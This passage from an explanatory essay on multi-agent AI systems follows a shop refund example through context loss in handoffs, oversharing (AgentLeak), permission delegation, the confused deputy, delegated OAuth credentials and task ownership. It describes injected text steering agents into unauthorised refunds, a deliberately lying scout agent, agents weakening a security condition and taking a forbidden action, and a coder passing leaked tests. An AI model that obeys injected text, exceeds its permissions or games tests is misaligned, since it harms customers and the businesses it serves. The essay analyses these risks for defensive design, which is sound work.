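Suppose each of the two charges was for $80, with $64 paid by card and $16 from a gift card. The payments specialist reverses one charge and reports "$80 refunded: $64 to card, $16 to gift card", with a confirmation number. The supervising agent then writes to the messages specialist, "Tell the customer we have refunded the duplicate charge of $80. She should see it on her card within five days."

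The messages specialist writes a polite, clear letter promising $80 on the card. The customer receives $64 and complains again. The letter follows the task message exactly, and the specialist could not have noticed the mistake because it had not been told about a gift card. The supervising agent had the right figures in its context but left them out of the sentence it wrote to the specialist.

*AppSci-Bench* measures this kind of loss by tracing failures to one of three causes: the supervising agent never obtained the information, the specialist received it and still made a mistake, or the supervising agent had it but left it out of every task message. Only the third counts as a hand-off loss, and it affected 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. The losses were concentrated in compliance review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. Harder tasks might cause both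 the omission and the low score, so the difference doesn't reliably show how much damage the omissions did. The count includes only omissions that the researchers could trace to a particular missing field, and they say that most context loss is hard to measure.

### The refund with too much context

Now suppose the supervising agent avoids the risk by sending the customer's full payment history. The messages specialist then has the $64 and the $16, along with three years of purchases, two late instalments and a note from last spring that the fraud team had looked at her account.

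The letter might contain an obvious error, such as the amount of an older refund. It might mention the late instalments, because a model may use a fact just because it is in its context. Even if the letter is perfect, an agent whose only job is to write letters now has the fraud note in its context, and so does any log of that context. The employee would see no sign of this. If an outside company runs the agent, the shop has also sent the note to that company.

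### How summaries remove doubt

An accurate result can still mislead. Suppose the records specialist finds the two charges and one order, then tries the old archive, which doesn't respond. The specialist reports "two charges, one order", and the supervising agent takes this to mean that no second order exists, though there could be one in the archive.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) documents the same problem in web search. In one case, a supervising agent told its specialist to get a GDP growth figure from the World Bank's website, but the site's robots policy kept the specialist from opening the page. Unless the specialist reports such a failure in its answer, the supervising agent can't tell whether the figure doesn't exist or the page couldn't be opened. A single agent would have the error message in its context.

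Later agents can then state a conclusion more confidently than the evidence supports. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting run in which the first agents in a chain found little of substance, no later agent checked their findings, and the chain still ended with a confident probability.

A doubt can also remain in the text but no longer affect what the next agent does. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied firm conditions in invented office tasks, such as a rule that nobody may send a document outside the company before a security review. One model call reviewed the task and correctly found that the approval was missing. A second wrote the handoff, and a third, which couldn't see the policy itself, chose what to do. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality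 to complete afterwards, and the third call asked to send the document.

When the handoff carried the condition unchanged, the forbidden action never occurred. The researchers then compared ways of shortening it, with 48 runs each. A light summary weakened the condition in 25% of runs, but none of those ended in the forbidden action, which shows that a run can end well even when the handoff weakens the condition. What they call a normal handoff weakened it every time and led to the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. That figure depends partly on the setup, because the final call had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. A more cautious agent would do less harm with the same text, but the condition was weakened before that agent was involved.

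### An early classification of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited attempt to count how teams of agents fail. It draws on traces from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI, and distinguishes 14 kinds of failure in three classes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled all 1,642 traces.

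| Class | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification, or doesn't recognise that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or doesn't ask for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | An agent stops too early, or approves a wrong result |

The percentages come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same classification to its own system's runs. The paper is not entirely clear about whether they describe those runs or the original traces, so they are best read as rough proportions.

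Failures to pass on information are a fairly small part of the total. Within the second class, not asking for clarification accounts for 6.8% of all failures and drifting off the task for 7.4%. The other four kinds (withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, restarting the conversation and acting against one's own reasoning) together account for 18.1%. Some failures in the other classes surely begin with a poor task message too, but labels of this sort don't always record the cause.

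These figures describe the systems of their time, many of which kept all agents in one shared process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a newer classification of failures for agents that each hold a private context. It finds that three of the older kinds of failure, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise among such agents, and it adds others, such as a capability that no other agent discovers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues also argued that better models alone would not remove the failures, because even a group of capable people can fail in a badly designed organisation. Anthropic's more recent experiments partly contradict this argument.

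### A private fact and an unreliable source

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a test from human psychology called the hidden profile. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two properties to buy, and then vote. The facts that all four have favour the wrong option, but individual agents also hold facts that nobody else has, and these should settle the choice in favour of the right one. The group succeeds only if an agent recognises that its private fact is decisive and mentions it, and the others give that fact more weight than the apparent consensus.

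A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other Claude models. The groups had all the facts between them, and the models could use those facts, but most groups failed to combine them. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models suggests that a better model can help a great deal, at least with this failure.

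The groups had no supervising agent. One that questioned each member separately would probably do better, but it would still have to know what to ask. If only the records specialist has seen that the customer phoned the shop between the two charges, and it doesn't think the call is worth reporting, the supervising agent is unlikely to ask about phone calls.

Anthropic's other experiment tests the agent that receives information. This listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it can't observe. It relies on four scripted scouts, each of which reports on part of the situation, such as the speed of a certain road. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter. The listener isn't warned, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

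Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averages all the reports and one that drops a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better.

Most supervising agents are in a worse position than this listener. The shop has one records specialist, and no other agent reads the same charges, so no second report can contradict a wrong one. This is true whether the specialist lies or makes an honest mistake. To get the overlap that made detection possible in the experiment, a builder would have to duplicate work by having two agents look up the same thing.

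Telling agents to be more suspicious would help them resist the lying scout, but Anthropic points out that suspicious listeners are also more likely to dismiss the one colleague who holds the decisive fact. Supervising agents are sometimes too distrustful already. In *Lost in Delegation*, they placed less trust in a specialist's research even though their instructions described the specialist as an expert in factual questions, and models in delegated setups more often sent queries that only rephrased earlier ones.

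### AgentLeak and the cost of excess

Agents can also tell each other too much. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. The researchers, at Polytechnique Montréal, had seen a scheduling agent in a medical workflow send a patient's complete medical record to another agent and then return a harmless appointment confirmation.

AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Half contain no attack, and the other half include an attempt to extract data, such as malicious text on a web page or a compromised tool. Each scenario has a "vault" of sensitive fields, typically 29, and a list of those the task requires, typically three. Two subject experts rated each item, and the list includes only items that satisfied both. The researchers ran each scenario twice on each of five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama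 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and two sizes of GPT-4o), once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and one worker. They excluded 21 pairs of runs, which left 4,979.

The researchers identify seven channels through which data can travel: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs, and stored files. The full measurement covered only the final output, messages, and memory. The researchers checked tool inputs and logs on 100 scenarios per model, and found unnecessary data in 62% to 86% of the tool inputs. They give only a demonstration for tool outputs and stored files.

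A run counts as a leak on a channel if at least one field appears there that shouldn't. The score is yes or no, so one needless phone number counts the same as an entire medical file. Software looks first for planted marker strings, then for patterns such as card numbers. A small language model then looks for paraphrases, such as a mention of treatment for diabetes in place of the diagnosis code. On a test set, the full procedure found 93% of real leaks and raised a false alarm on 4.8% of harmless passages. An expert who manually reviewed 100 detected leaks agreed with 94 of them.

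| Where unnecessary data appeared | Share of the 4,979 pairs |
|---|---|
| Final output of the single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of the team | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| At least one of the team's three channels | 68.9% |
| Messages or memory, while the final output was clean | 41.7% |

The team's final outputs were cleaner than the single agent's, possibly because the coordinator's prompt was more structured. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of dividing the work.

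**The 41.7%.** El Yagoubi and colleagues write that audits of final outputs miss 41.7% of violations. The figure is in fact a share of all runs: in 2,076 of 4,979, the final output was clean and the messages or memory were not. About 3,430 runs had a leak of any kind, so an audit of final outputs would have missed

2,076 ÷ 3,430 ≈ 61%

of the runs with a leak. The benchmark can't give the share of individual violations missed, because it doesn't count how many fields leaked in each run. For someone who has just read a clean final output, the most useful figure is a third one. About 3,625 runs ended with a clean output, and 57% of those had a leak inside.

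### How far AgentLeak's figures carry over

Deployed systems built on the same models probably have a lower rate than 68.8%. When the researchers tested four existing frameworks without attacks or defences, messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. The attacks in the main measurement don't explain the difference, although the researchers say they do, since messages leaked in 69.3% of the main runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. Something else about the main setup roughly doubled the rate, and the paper doesn't identify it.

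The strictness of the rule may also raise the figures. The paper says in one place that a field may be acceptable in a message between agents but not in a stored file, and in another that no vault data at all may be passed internally. Under the second version, a scheduling agent that passes on a patient's name has leaked it, though a hospital probably wouldn't consider that a leak.

The models, too, were old when the paper appeared, and they differed enormously. Messages leaked in 96.2% of runs with Mistral Large and 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. El Yagoubi and colleagues call the weakness architectural because messages leaked more than final outputs with every model, which is true, but a spread that wide means that the choice of model matters a great deal as well. (Claude's rate for final outputs, 3.3%, is lower than the detector's false-alarm rate on the test set, so it may be mostly noise.)

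Other differences suggest the opposite. A deeper tree of agents has many more places for data to spread than a worker and a coordinator, who exchange few messages. And when a system copies the full history to each specialist, the model doesn't choose what to share. If the conversation contains a single unnecessary field, so does every copy, and every such handoff is a leak under AgentLeak's rule.

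AgentLeak separates three levels: an agent shares more than the task needs, the extra copies raise the chance that data will escape, and an unauthorised person obtains it. It measures the first, which is well short of a breach. Even so, that level may violate data protection laws that require organisations to minimise their use of personal data, though the paper offers no legal opinion. The practical harm of oversharing is modest if all the agents run inside one shop on the same customer database, but considerably greater if the messages specialist belongs to a marketing company.

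### Sending less without sending too little

The evidence suggests that models often leave out needed information and include unneeded information at the same time, so a builder may not be able to reduce omissions simply by accepting some excess. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 33 commercial models brief a team. Each of 110 scenarios lists the roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and up to 13 fragments of information in random order, one of which is useless to everyone. The model has to give every role exactly the fragments that role needs. It lists the fragments for each role in half of the tests and writes the task messages in the other half.

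On average, the models got a whole scenario right 17.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.7%. In the listing tests, the average model gave a fragment to a role that shouldn't have had it about 2.2 times per scenario. The models also left out background that several roles needed. Reviewers didn't get it in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on the team's design.

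*PerspectiveGap* fails a whole scenario for a single mistake, which makes its pass rates look harsh. It also relies on its own answer key, and no agents worked from the task messages. Still, the models often omitted the common background, so oversharing alone doesn't explain their failures. The paper also shows that oversharing can undermine the work as well as privacy. If a coder receives the secret tests meant for the reviewer, it can write a program that passes those tests and does nothing else properly.

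Telling agents to keep information private has little effect on what they share with each other. AgentLeak tested defences in scenarios without attacks and found that a privacy instruction reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 1% but did not reduce internal leaks, because it did not cover messages or memory.

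Filtering the messages themselves works much better. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a program that masks every vault field not on a channel's allowed list, and tested it on 120 scenarios in two frameworks. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where agents legitimately needed to share data. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, banning agents from sharing any sensitive data cut completion to between 35% and 65%. The program took the list of fields each task required from the benchmark, an advantage a shop wouldn't have.

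Naming the fields in advance can also prevent omissions. Sun, Wang and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of which had lost their condition, and added four fields to each, stating that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. Over two runs of each handoff, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The first field had the largest effect. Without it, the rate was 7.0%, and in a related test that added only the missing prerequisite, the rate was still 73.4%. Agents apparently need to be told to stop when an approval is missing, even when they can read that it is missing.

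Other systems require fields about the work itself. In *LCM*, a subagent must state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it is keeping before it can delegate further, so that it can't pass on the entire task. A message can also point to information instead of containing it. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, the supervising agent now names the skill file that a subagent should load, which takes one line and avoids losing anything in paraphrase. Similarly, the shop could send the messages specialist a refund number to look up, provided that the specialist is allowed to open only that record.

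For the refund letter, a form with five fields would be enough: the customer's name, the order number, the amount going to the card, the amount going to the gift card, and the expected date. It would have prevented both the promise of $80 and the disclosure of the fraud note. But the form works because its designer remembered gift cards. The shop can write such forms for the cases it sees every week, which are also the cases that a fixed workflow handles well. For a request that nobody foresaw, the supervising agent has to decide what the next agent needs to know, and most models in *PerspectiveGap* failed at that task.

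## How permissions pass from one agent to the next

When the supervising agent tells the payments specialist to refund $80, the specialist can do it because a builder gave it a payment tool and the payment system accepts the credential (a digital key that identifies the caller) sent with the tool's requests. The supervising agent's instruction doesn't grant this ability, and nothing forces the instruction to match what the specialist is able to do.

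A missing permission is easier to notice than an unnecessary one, because only the missing one makes a tool call return an error. If the records specialist's database account can also change addresses, every refund will still work, and the shop may learn of the extra permission only when the agent changes an address.

### Least privilege along the chain

The rule of least privilege gives each program only the permissions its job requires. In a delegation tree, a parent also shouldn't be able to pass on more than it has. A child's permissions should therefore lie within the overlap of its parent's permissions and what its own task needs:

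child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ what the child's task needs

If every step follows this rule, permissions can shrink on the way down the tree but never grow. They start with what the person is allowed to do, so if the employee may refund at most $100, no agent working for her should be able to refund $500, however deep in the tree it is.

In the refund case, the supervising agent has no payment tool, so if permissions covered only an agent's own tools, the payments specialist would have nothing to inherit. The supervising agent's permissions have to include what it can do through other agents, just as a shop manager may approve a refund without having a key to the till.

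| Agent | What this task needs | What the agent should be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising agent | Assign work to the three specialists and reply to the employee | Open records, move money or write to customers directly |
| Records specialist | Read this customer's recent charges and orders | Change a record, or read another customer's |
| Payments specialist | Refund one named charge, up to its amount | Refund other charges, or pay anyone new |
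| Messages specialist | Send one message to the customer's address on file | Read her payment history, or write to another address |

These permissions are narrower than the agents' job titles suggest. A builder who sets permissions in advance can let the payments specialist make refunds, but can't know which charge it will have to refund. To limit the specialist to one charge, the system has to issue the permission during the run, and something has to decide what the permission covers. If the supervising agent decides, its mistakes about the task will also cause mistakes in the permissions. A permission can also be too narrow. One that covered only refunds to cards would have blocked the refund of the $16 the customer had paid by gift card.

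### When every agent has every tool

Suppose the shop built its refund system in OpenAI's Multi-agent interface, where all agents share the same tools, and gave it three functions: reading records, making refunds and sending messages. Each of the four agents could call all three functions, so there would be twelve combinations of agent and tool, although the task needs only three. The agent that reads customers' complaints could issue refunds, and only its instructions would discourage it from doing so.

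The developer can restore some limits, because the application runs these functions and OpenAI labels the items in its response with the name of the agent that produced them. The application could refuse any refund request that doesn't come from "/root/payments". In OpenAI's sample code, the function that handles tool calls receives only the tool's name and arguments, so a developer who copies the sample won't have this check. The check is also weak if the root agent chooses the names, since any subagent it called "payments" would pass.

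A safer design would leave the refund function out of the first request. Once the agents had found the charge, the application could issue the refund in a separate step. Sharing tools matters much less for the jobs OpenAI recommends, such as having three agents read the same code.

### Restricting tools by role

In *Mozi*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a drug discovery system in which a supervising agent assigns work to specialists such as a research worker and a computation worker. They argue that an agent searching the literature shouldn't be able to overwrite experimental data or start computationally demanding docking simulations, which estimate how a molecule fits a protein. In strict mode, which the system uses in production, hard-coded filtering limits each worker to the tools its role allows. Permissive mode, used for debugging, gives every worker the full set of tools,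 so the protection depends on somebody remembering to switch back to strict mode afterwards.

Claude Code leaves more to the builder. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents*, each custom subagent has a settings file where the builder can list allowed tools under `tools` and forbidden ones under `disallowedTools`. If a tool appears in both fields, the subagent doesn't get it. If the builder fills in neither, the subagent inherits nearly all the tools of the main conversation. *Building an internal agent* describes a similar choice between listing each subagent's tools and letting it inherit everything.

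Because agents inherit permissions by default, a small mistake can leave an agent with tools its builder meant to deny. Claude Code ignores unrecognised field names and reports no error during the session, so if a builder types `disallowedTool` instead of `disallowedTools`, the agent keeps every tool listed there.

Tool lists are also coarse. A builder can't use `disallowedTools` to block a single command, because an entry for one command removes the whole command-line tool. For finer control, Claude Code can run a hook before each tool call. In Anthropic's example, a subagent may read a database but not change it. The hook runs a script that searches each command for seven words, including INSERT and DELETE, and blocks the command if it finds one. The script would miss REPLACE, which some databases use to overwrite rows, and it would block a harmless search for complaints containing the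 word "update". A database account with read-only access would be more reliable, because the database would refuse any changes.

Both Claude Code and Codex let some of the parent's looser settings override a child's stricter ones. In Claude Code, a permission mode determines which actions need a person's approval. If the main conversation skips these approvals, its subagents do too, whatever mode their own files specify. In Codex, subagents inherit the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach, and a builder can mark a particular agent as read-only. But OpenAI says Codex reapplies any sandbox or approval choices the person made during the session, even if the agent's file sets different defaults. A person who relaxes the settings for one job may therefore give write access to a reviewer that its builder had marked read-only, whereas the overlap rule would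 apply the stricter setting.

A subagent in Claude Code can also have tools that its parent lacks. The `mcpServers` field connects it to outside services that the main conversation can't reach, which keeps the descriptions of those tools out of the main context. The refund system has the same design, since only one specialist has the payment tool. A supervising agent that lacks a tool can still have it used by asking the specialist.

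This may be why some builders are unimpressed by such restrictions. *Building an internal agent* takes the view that giving subagents less access doesn't make a system meaningfully more secure, though isolating the agents that fetch outside material from those that reach internal systems might add friction. This seems partly right, because an agent that reads a hostile web page can return the page's instructions to its parent, which may pass them to an agent with more access. But a records specialist without a payment tool still can't pay anyone by itself, which prevents many accidents.

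### Why a prompt is a weaker restriction than code

The payments specialist's prompt can include an instruction never to refund more than $100. The model will probably comply, but if it doesn't and the prompt is the only safeguard, the refund will go through.

A limit in code applies after the model has produced its request. If the payment function rejects amounts above $100, a request for $500 returns an error however the model words it. The limit also doesn't depend on the context. A prompt can weaken when a system shortens the context or one agent paraphrases the prompt for another, as happened to the firm conditions in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. AgentLeak's tests showed the same contrast between a privacy instruction and a filter in code.

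Restrictions enforced by code can also fail. On macOS and Linux, if the builder forgets to make Anthropic's database script executable, the hook fails and blocks nothing. If the person hasn't marked a project's folder as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in that project's subagent files but still runs the subagents. In both cases the subagent keeps working without its restriction, though the settings file would look correct at a glance. Builders can catch these failures by testing the restriction. Anthropic suggests asking the subagent to run an UPDATE command to see whether the hook blocks it. A test like this is more reliable for code than for a prompt, because a script will treat the same command the same way next time.

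Code can enforce only what someone can state exactly, such as an amount, a recipient or an order number. Deciding whether two charges are duplicates can take judgement, and the shop has to leave some of that to the model and its instructions. It makes sense to put the limits in code and use the prompt for the rest.

### The confused deputy

Permissions that work as designed can still serve the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. The company had therefore given the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

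Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence for the directory. It was supposed to use the first for debugging output and the second for statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one to use. Making the compiler reject the billing file by name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and might later hold more. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found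 that some programs needed more than two.

A supervising agent can get into the same position. Suppose the customer's complaint ends with "please also refund my orders from March and April". She doesn't have permission to issue refunds. The records specialist includes the sentence in its result, the supervising agent treats it as part of the job, and the payments specialist receives an ordinary task message to refund three charges. The payment system accepts a valid credential and pays. The customer has used the shop's authority to refund herself, and every permission check has passed.

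The same thing can happen without any stray text. Suppose a trainee who may refund up to $50 asks the system for an $80 refund, and the payments specialist's credential allows $500. If the payment system checks only that credential, the request passes the check.

An agent is in one respect easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler. The compiler kept the user's file name separate from its own, and its only mistake was using the wrong authority. A language model receives the employee's request and the customer's complaint as text in the same context, so it can also lose track of who asked for what. The payments specialist may then receive the instruction "refund these three charges", with no record of where two of them came from.

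Hardy's solution is to use capabilities. A capability both identifies a particular thing and authorises its holder to act on it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name, and could not have supplied one for the billing file. In the refund case, the payments specialist would have no general permission to make refunds. It would need a token limited to one charge and a maximum amount. The shop's software would issue that token when the employee selected the charge. The customer's request about March and April would arrive without tokens, so those refunds would fail.

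The protection depends on who chooses what to authorise. If the supervising agent can obtain a token for any charge that the employee may refund, the customer's sentence can lead it to obtain tokens for three charges. The shop would then have to either limit the agent to charges that a person has selected or accept some of the risk that capabilities were supposed to remove.

### ServiceNow's default settings

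Some products let agents call one another unless an administrator prevents it. ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other internal services, with a set of AI agents called Now Assist. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for such software, reported that three default settings together made this possible:

- the default language model supports agent discovery, which lets the system find another agent that can do a task;
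- agents deployed to the same channel automatically join the same team;
- publishing an agent marks it as discoverable.

As a result, an agent that sorts help-desk tickets could call one that edits records, even though nobody had put the two in the same workflow. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to make the risks clearer. AppOmni's Aaron Costello agreed that this was not a bug, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025).

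The defaults are convenient, but a builder who publishes two agents may be letting one use the other without having considered whether it should. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into separate teams, each containing only those needed for a specific task. AppOmni sells a monitoring product, but following this advice doesn't require buying it.

When one agent calls another, what the second agent can do depends on whose permissions it uses. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user" with the permissions of the person who invoked it. This solves the trainee's case, since an agent working for the trainee can't exceed the trainee's limit. It helps much less with an administrator, whose agents would all have an administrator's permissions even for sorting tickets, because the default doesn't take into account what the task needs.

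In December 2025, ServiceNow added "role masking", a feature that covers the second half of the rule. A role in ServiceNow is a named set of permissions, and role masking limits an agent to the roles on an approved list. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (May 2026) describes masks applied in turn to the workflow, the agent and, for some tools, the tool. At each level, the system keeps only the roles that remain from the previous level and are also on the new list.

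Roles pass from the employee to the workflow to the payments agent almost exactly as the overlap rule describes. Suppose the employee has roles for records, refunds and payroll. The workflow's list contains records and refunds, so it doesn't get payroll. The payments agent's list contains only refunds, so it doesn't get records either. Even if someone had mistakenly put payroll on the payments agent's list, the agent wouldn't get it, because the workflow doesn't have that role to pass on.

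Masking has two gaps. It works only if an administrator has set a system property to "true". Otherwise, according to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, agents inherit every role of the person who invokes them. Masking also doesn't apply to an agent that runs as an "AI user", a separate account with its own fixed roles. ServiceNow notes that this can give an agent elevated access. For example, a payments agent running as an AI user could have permission to pay suppliers even if the employee who started the workflow doesn't.

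An access list still controls who can invoke such an agent, but the invoking person's own limits no longer apply to what it does. There are good reasons to build one. For example, a company may prefer to give payment system access to one agent rather than to every member of the help desk. But an agent that takes requests from people with fewer permissions than it has is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, so its builder should put narrow limits on each request it accepts.

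### Credentials that name the person and the agent

The payment system can apply the employee's $100 limit only if it can verify that the request comes from her. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one service act for a person at another without the person's password. An extension called token exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program exchange one credential for another for use in the next step. The program sends the person's credential, and optionally its own, to an authorization server, which checks them and issues a new one.

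The new credential can take two forms. With impersonation, it names only the employee, so the payment system can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, it names both. For the refund, the main contents of a delegated credential might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "employee-27",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-specialist",
    "act": { "sub": "supervising-agent" }
  }
}
```

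The first `sub` identifies the person, `scope` is what the credential permits, and `act` identifies the agent now acting for her. The inner `act` records the agent that acted before it. The payment system can then apply both the employee's limit and the specialist's, and reject whatever exceeds either.

The standard doesn't enforce the overlap rule by itself. The authorization server's policy determines whether each new credential is narrower than the last. Access decisions may be based on the person and the current agent, but not on earlier agents in the chain, which are listed for information only. So a payment system that follows the standard wouldn't refuse a refund because an untrusted agent appeared earlier in the chain, though an investigator could see that agent's name afterwards.

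*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents. It proposes one credential for the person, another that describes the agent, and a third in which the person authorises that agent within stated limits. It also proposes translating permissions expressed in ordinary language into access rules that others can audit. "Nothing over $100" would translate easily, but "only if it's really a duplicate" would be harder because the payment system can't check it without information about the orders.

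A valid credential proves that a server the payment system trusts issued it, that nobody has altered it since, and that it names a certain person, agent and scope. It doesn't necessarily prove that the named agent sent it, since anyone with a copy of an ordinary OAuth credential can use it unless the system ties it to a secret key. It also can't prove that the employee wanted this particular refund or that the agent was following her request. If the customer's sentence about March and April led to two extra refunds, the credentials for both would carry the employee's name and the log would seem to show that she had authorised them, but that wouldn't settle whether she should answer for them.

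The payment system also can't distinguish one agent's requests from another's unless the shop's application in OpenAI's interface obtains a separate credential for each agent.

Token exchange was standardized before these systems existed, but work on applying it to agents is more recent and still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of AI agents, which proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments on how to use existing standards such as OAuth. Delegation between companies is even harder. If an outside firm runs the payments specialist, that firm has to trust the server that issued the shop's credential, and the two companies have to agree on what "refund" permits.

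## Who owns a piece of work and who answers for it

If the customer's stray sentence leads to two refunds the employee never asked for, the shop will want to know which agent should have stopped them and who has to answer for them. A task owner is the agent or person currently responsible for finishing a piece of work, and the owner can change several times a minute. The accountable party is the person or organisation that must answer for the outcome, whichever agent did the work. The payments specialist owns the refund until it returns a confirmation number, but the shop must answer to the customer if the refund is wrong.

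### Work that a supervising agent assigns

Under a supervising agent, the agent that receives a task message owns the task. A specialist can give part of the job to a helper but remains responsible to its parent for the whole result. Once the specialist delivers that result, the supervising agent owns the next step. In a handoff, by contrast, the new agent takes over everything unfinished in the conversation.

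When task messages overlap, the same work has two owners, as when Anthropic's early subagents duplicated each other's research on supply chains. Gaps between task messages are harder to notice. Suppose the payment system issues a confirmation number for a refund, but the customer's bank rejects the money that night because she has cancelled the card. The payments specialist has finished, and the supervising agent has told the employee that the refund is on its way. Every agent did its job, but nobody owns the returned money because no task message covered a rejected payment.

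An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 report illustrates how much agents can miss when each is assigned its own area. In one arrangement, agents searched for security flaws in the core code of open-source programs, each working alone on its own section. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look in 15 programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the assigned agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the self-directed group found 266 using 27 million.

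About half of the group's discoveries were outside the core code, where no assigned agent had been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at roughly the same rate per token. Their findings overlapped on only 12 flaws. The assigned agents found nine that the much larger group missed, so letting agents choose their own work evidently leaves gaps too.

### Work that agents claim for themselves

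*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler for the C programming language without a supervising agent. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file, called a lock, in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git, the system that stored the shared code, forced the second to pick another. The owner did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and removed the lock.

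The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The locks worked well while there were many separate problems, such as hundreds of failing tests. But compiling the kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) was one giant task, and all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. To divide the task, Carlini had to write a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different bugs.

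Locks also cause trouble when the agent holding one stops, because the task still looks taken and nobody does it. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally stop the program that was running it. A lock that expires after an hour would free the task, but a slow agent could then lose its claim and two agents would do the same work. That does little harm if the task is a code review, but a duplicate refund costs money, so a shop should probably have a person check an abandoned refund before another agent takes it over.

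Agents are also unlikely to claim some kinds of work. Carlini's agents usually picked the "next most obvious" problem. Language models often rewrite functions that already exist, so he made one agent responsible for merging duplicates. He assigned another to documentation and a third to criticising the overall design. Although the system relied on agents choosing their own tasks, a person had to assign the jobs that concerned the whole project.

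Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, all 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". A lock would have caught the identical names, but not two agents describing the same job in different words.

### Ownership of files in the game-building experiment

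The experiment itself gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five models and three prompts:

- a basic prompt, which told the agents to form teams and work together;
- a prompt with set roles, which named the kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing;
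- a "CEO hierarchy" prompt, which made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Naming a chief executive doesn't seem to have given the group effective leadership. However, Anthropic's published charts average the three prompts together, so they can't show whether naming one helped at particular group sizes.

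Anthropic first measured the share of pull requests (proposals to add changes to the main code) that the agents merged. The share fell as the groups grew, and fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Each agent had done its own part, but none took on the job of merging the conflicting parts into the game.

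Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests. Anthropic's second measure, code sharing, helps to explain how. For one file, it is the proportion that other agents wrote. An agent's overall score averages this over all files, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger proportion. If *p* is the proportion of a file that the agent wrote, the score is

code sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ Σ *p*

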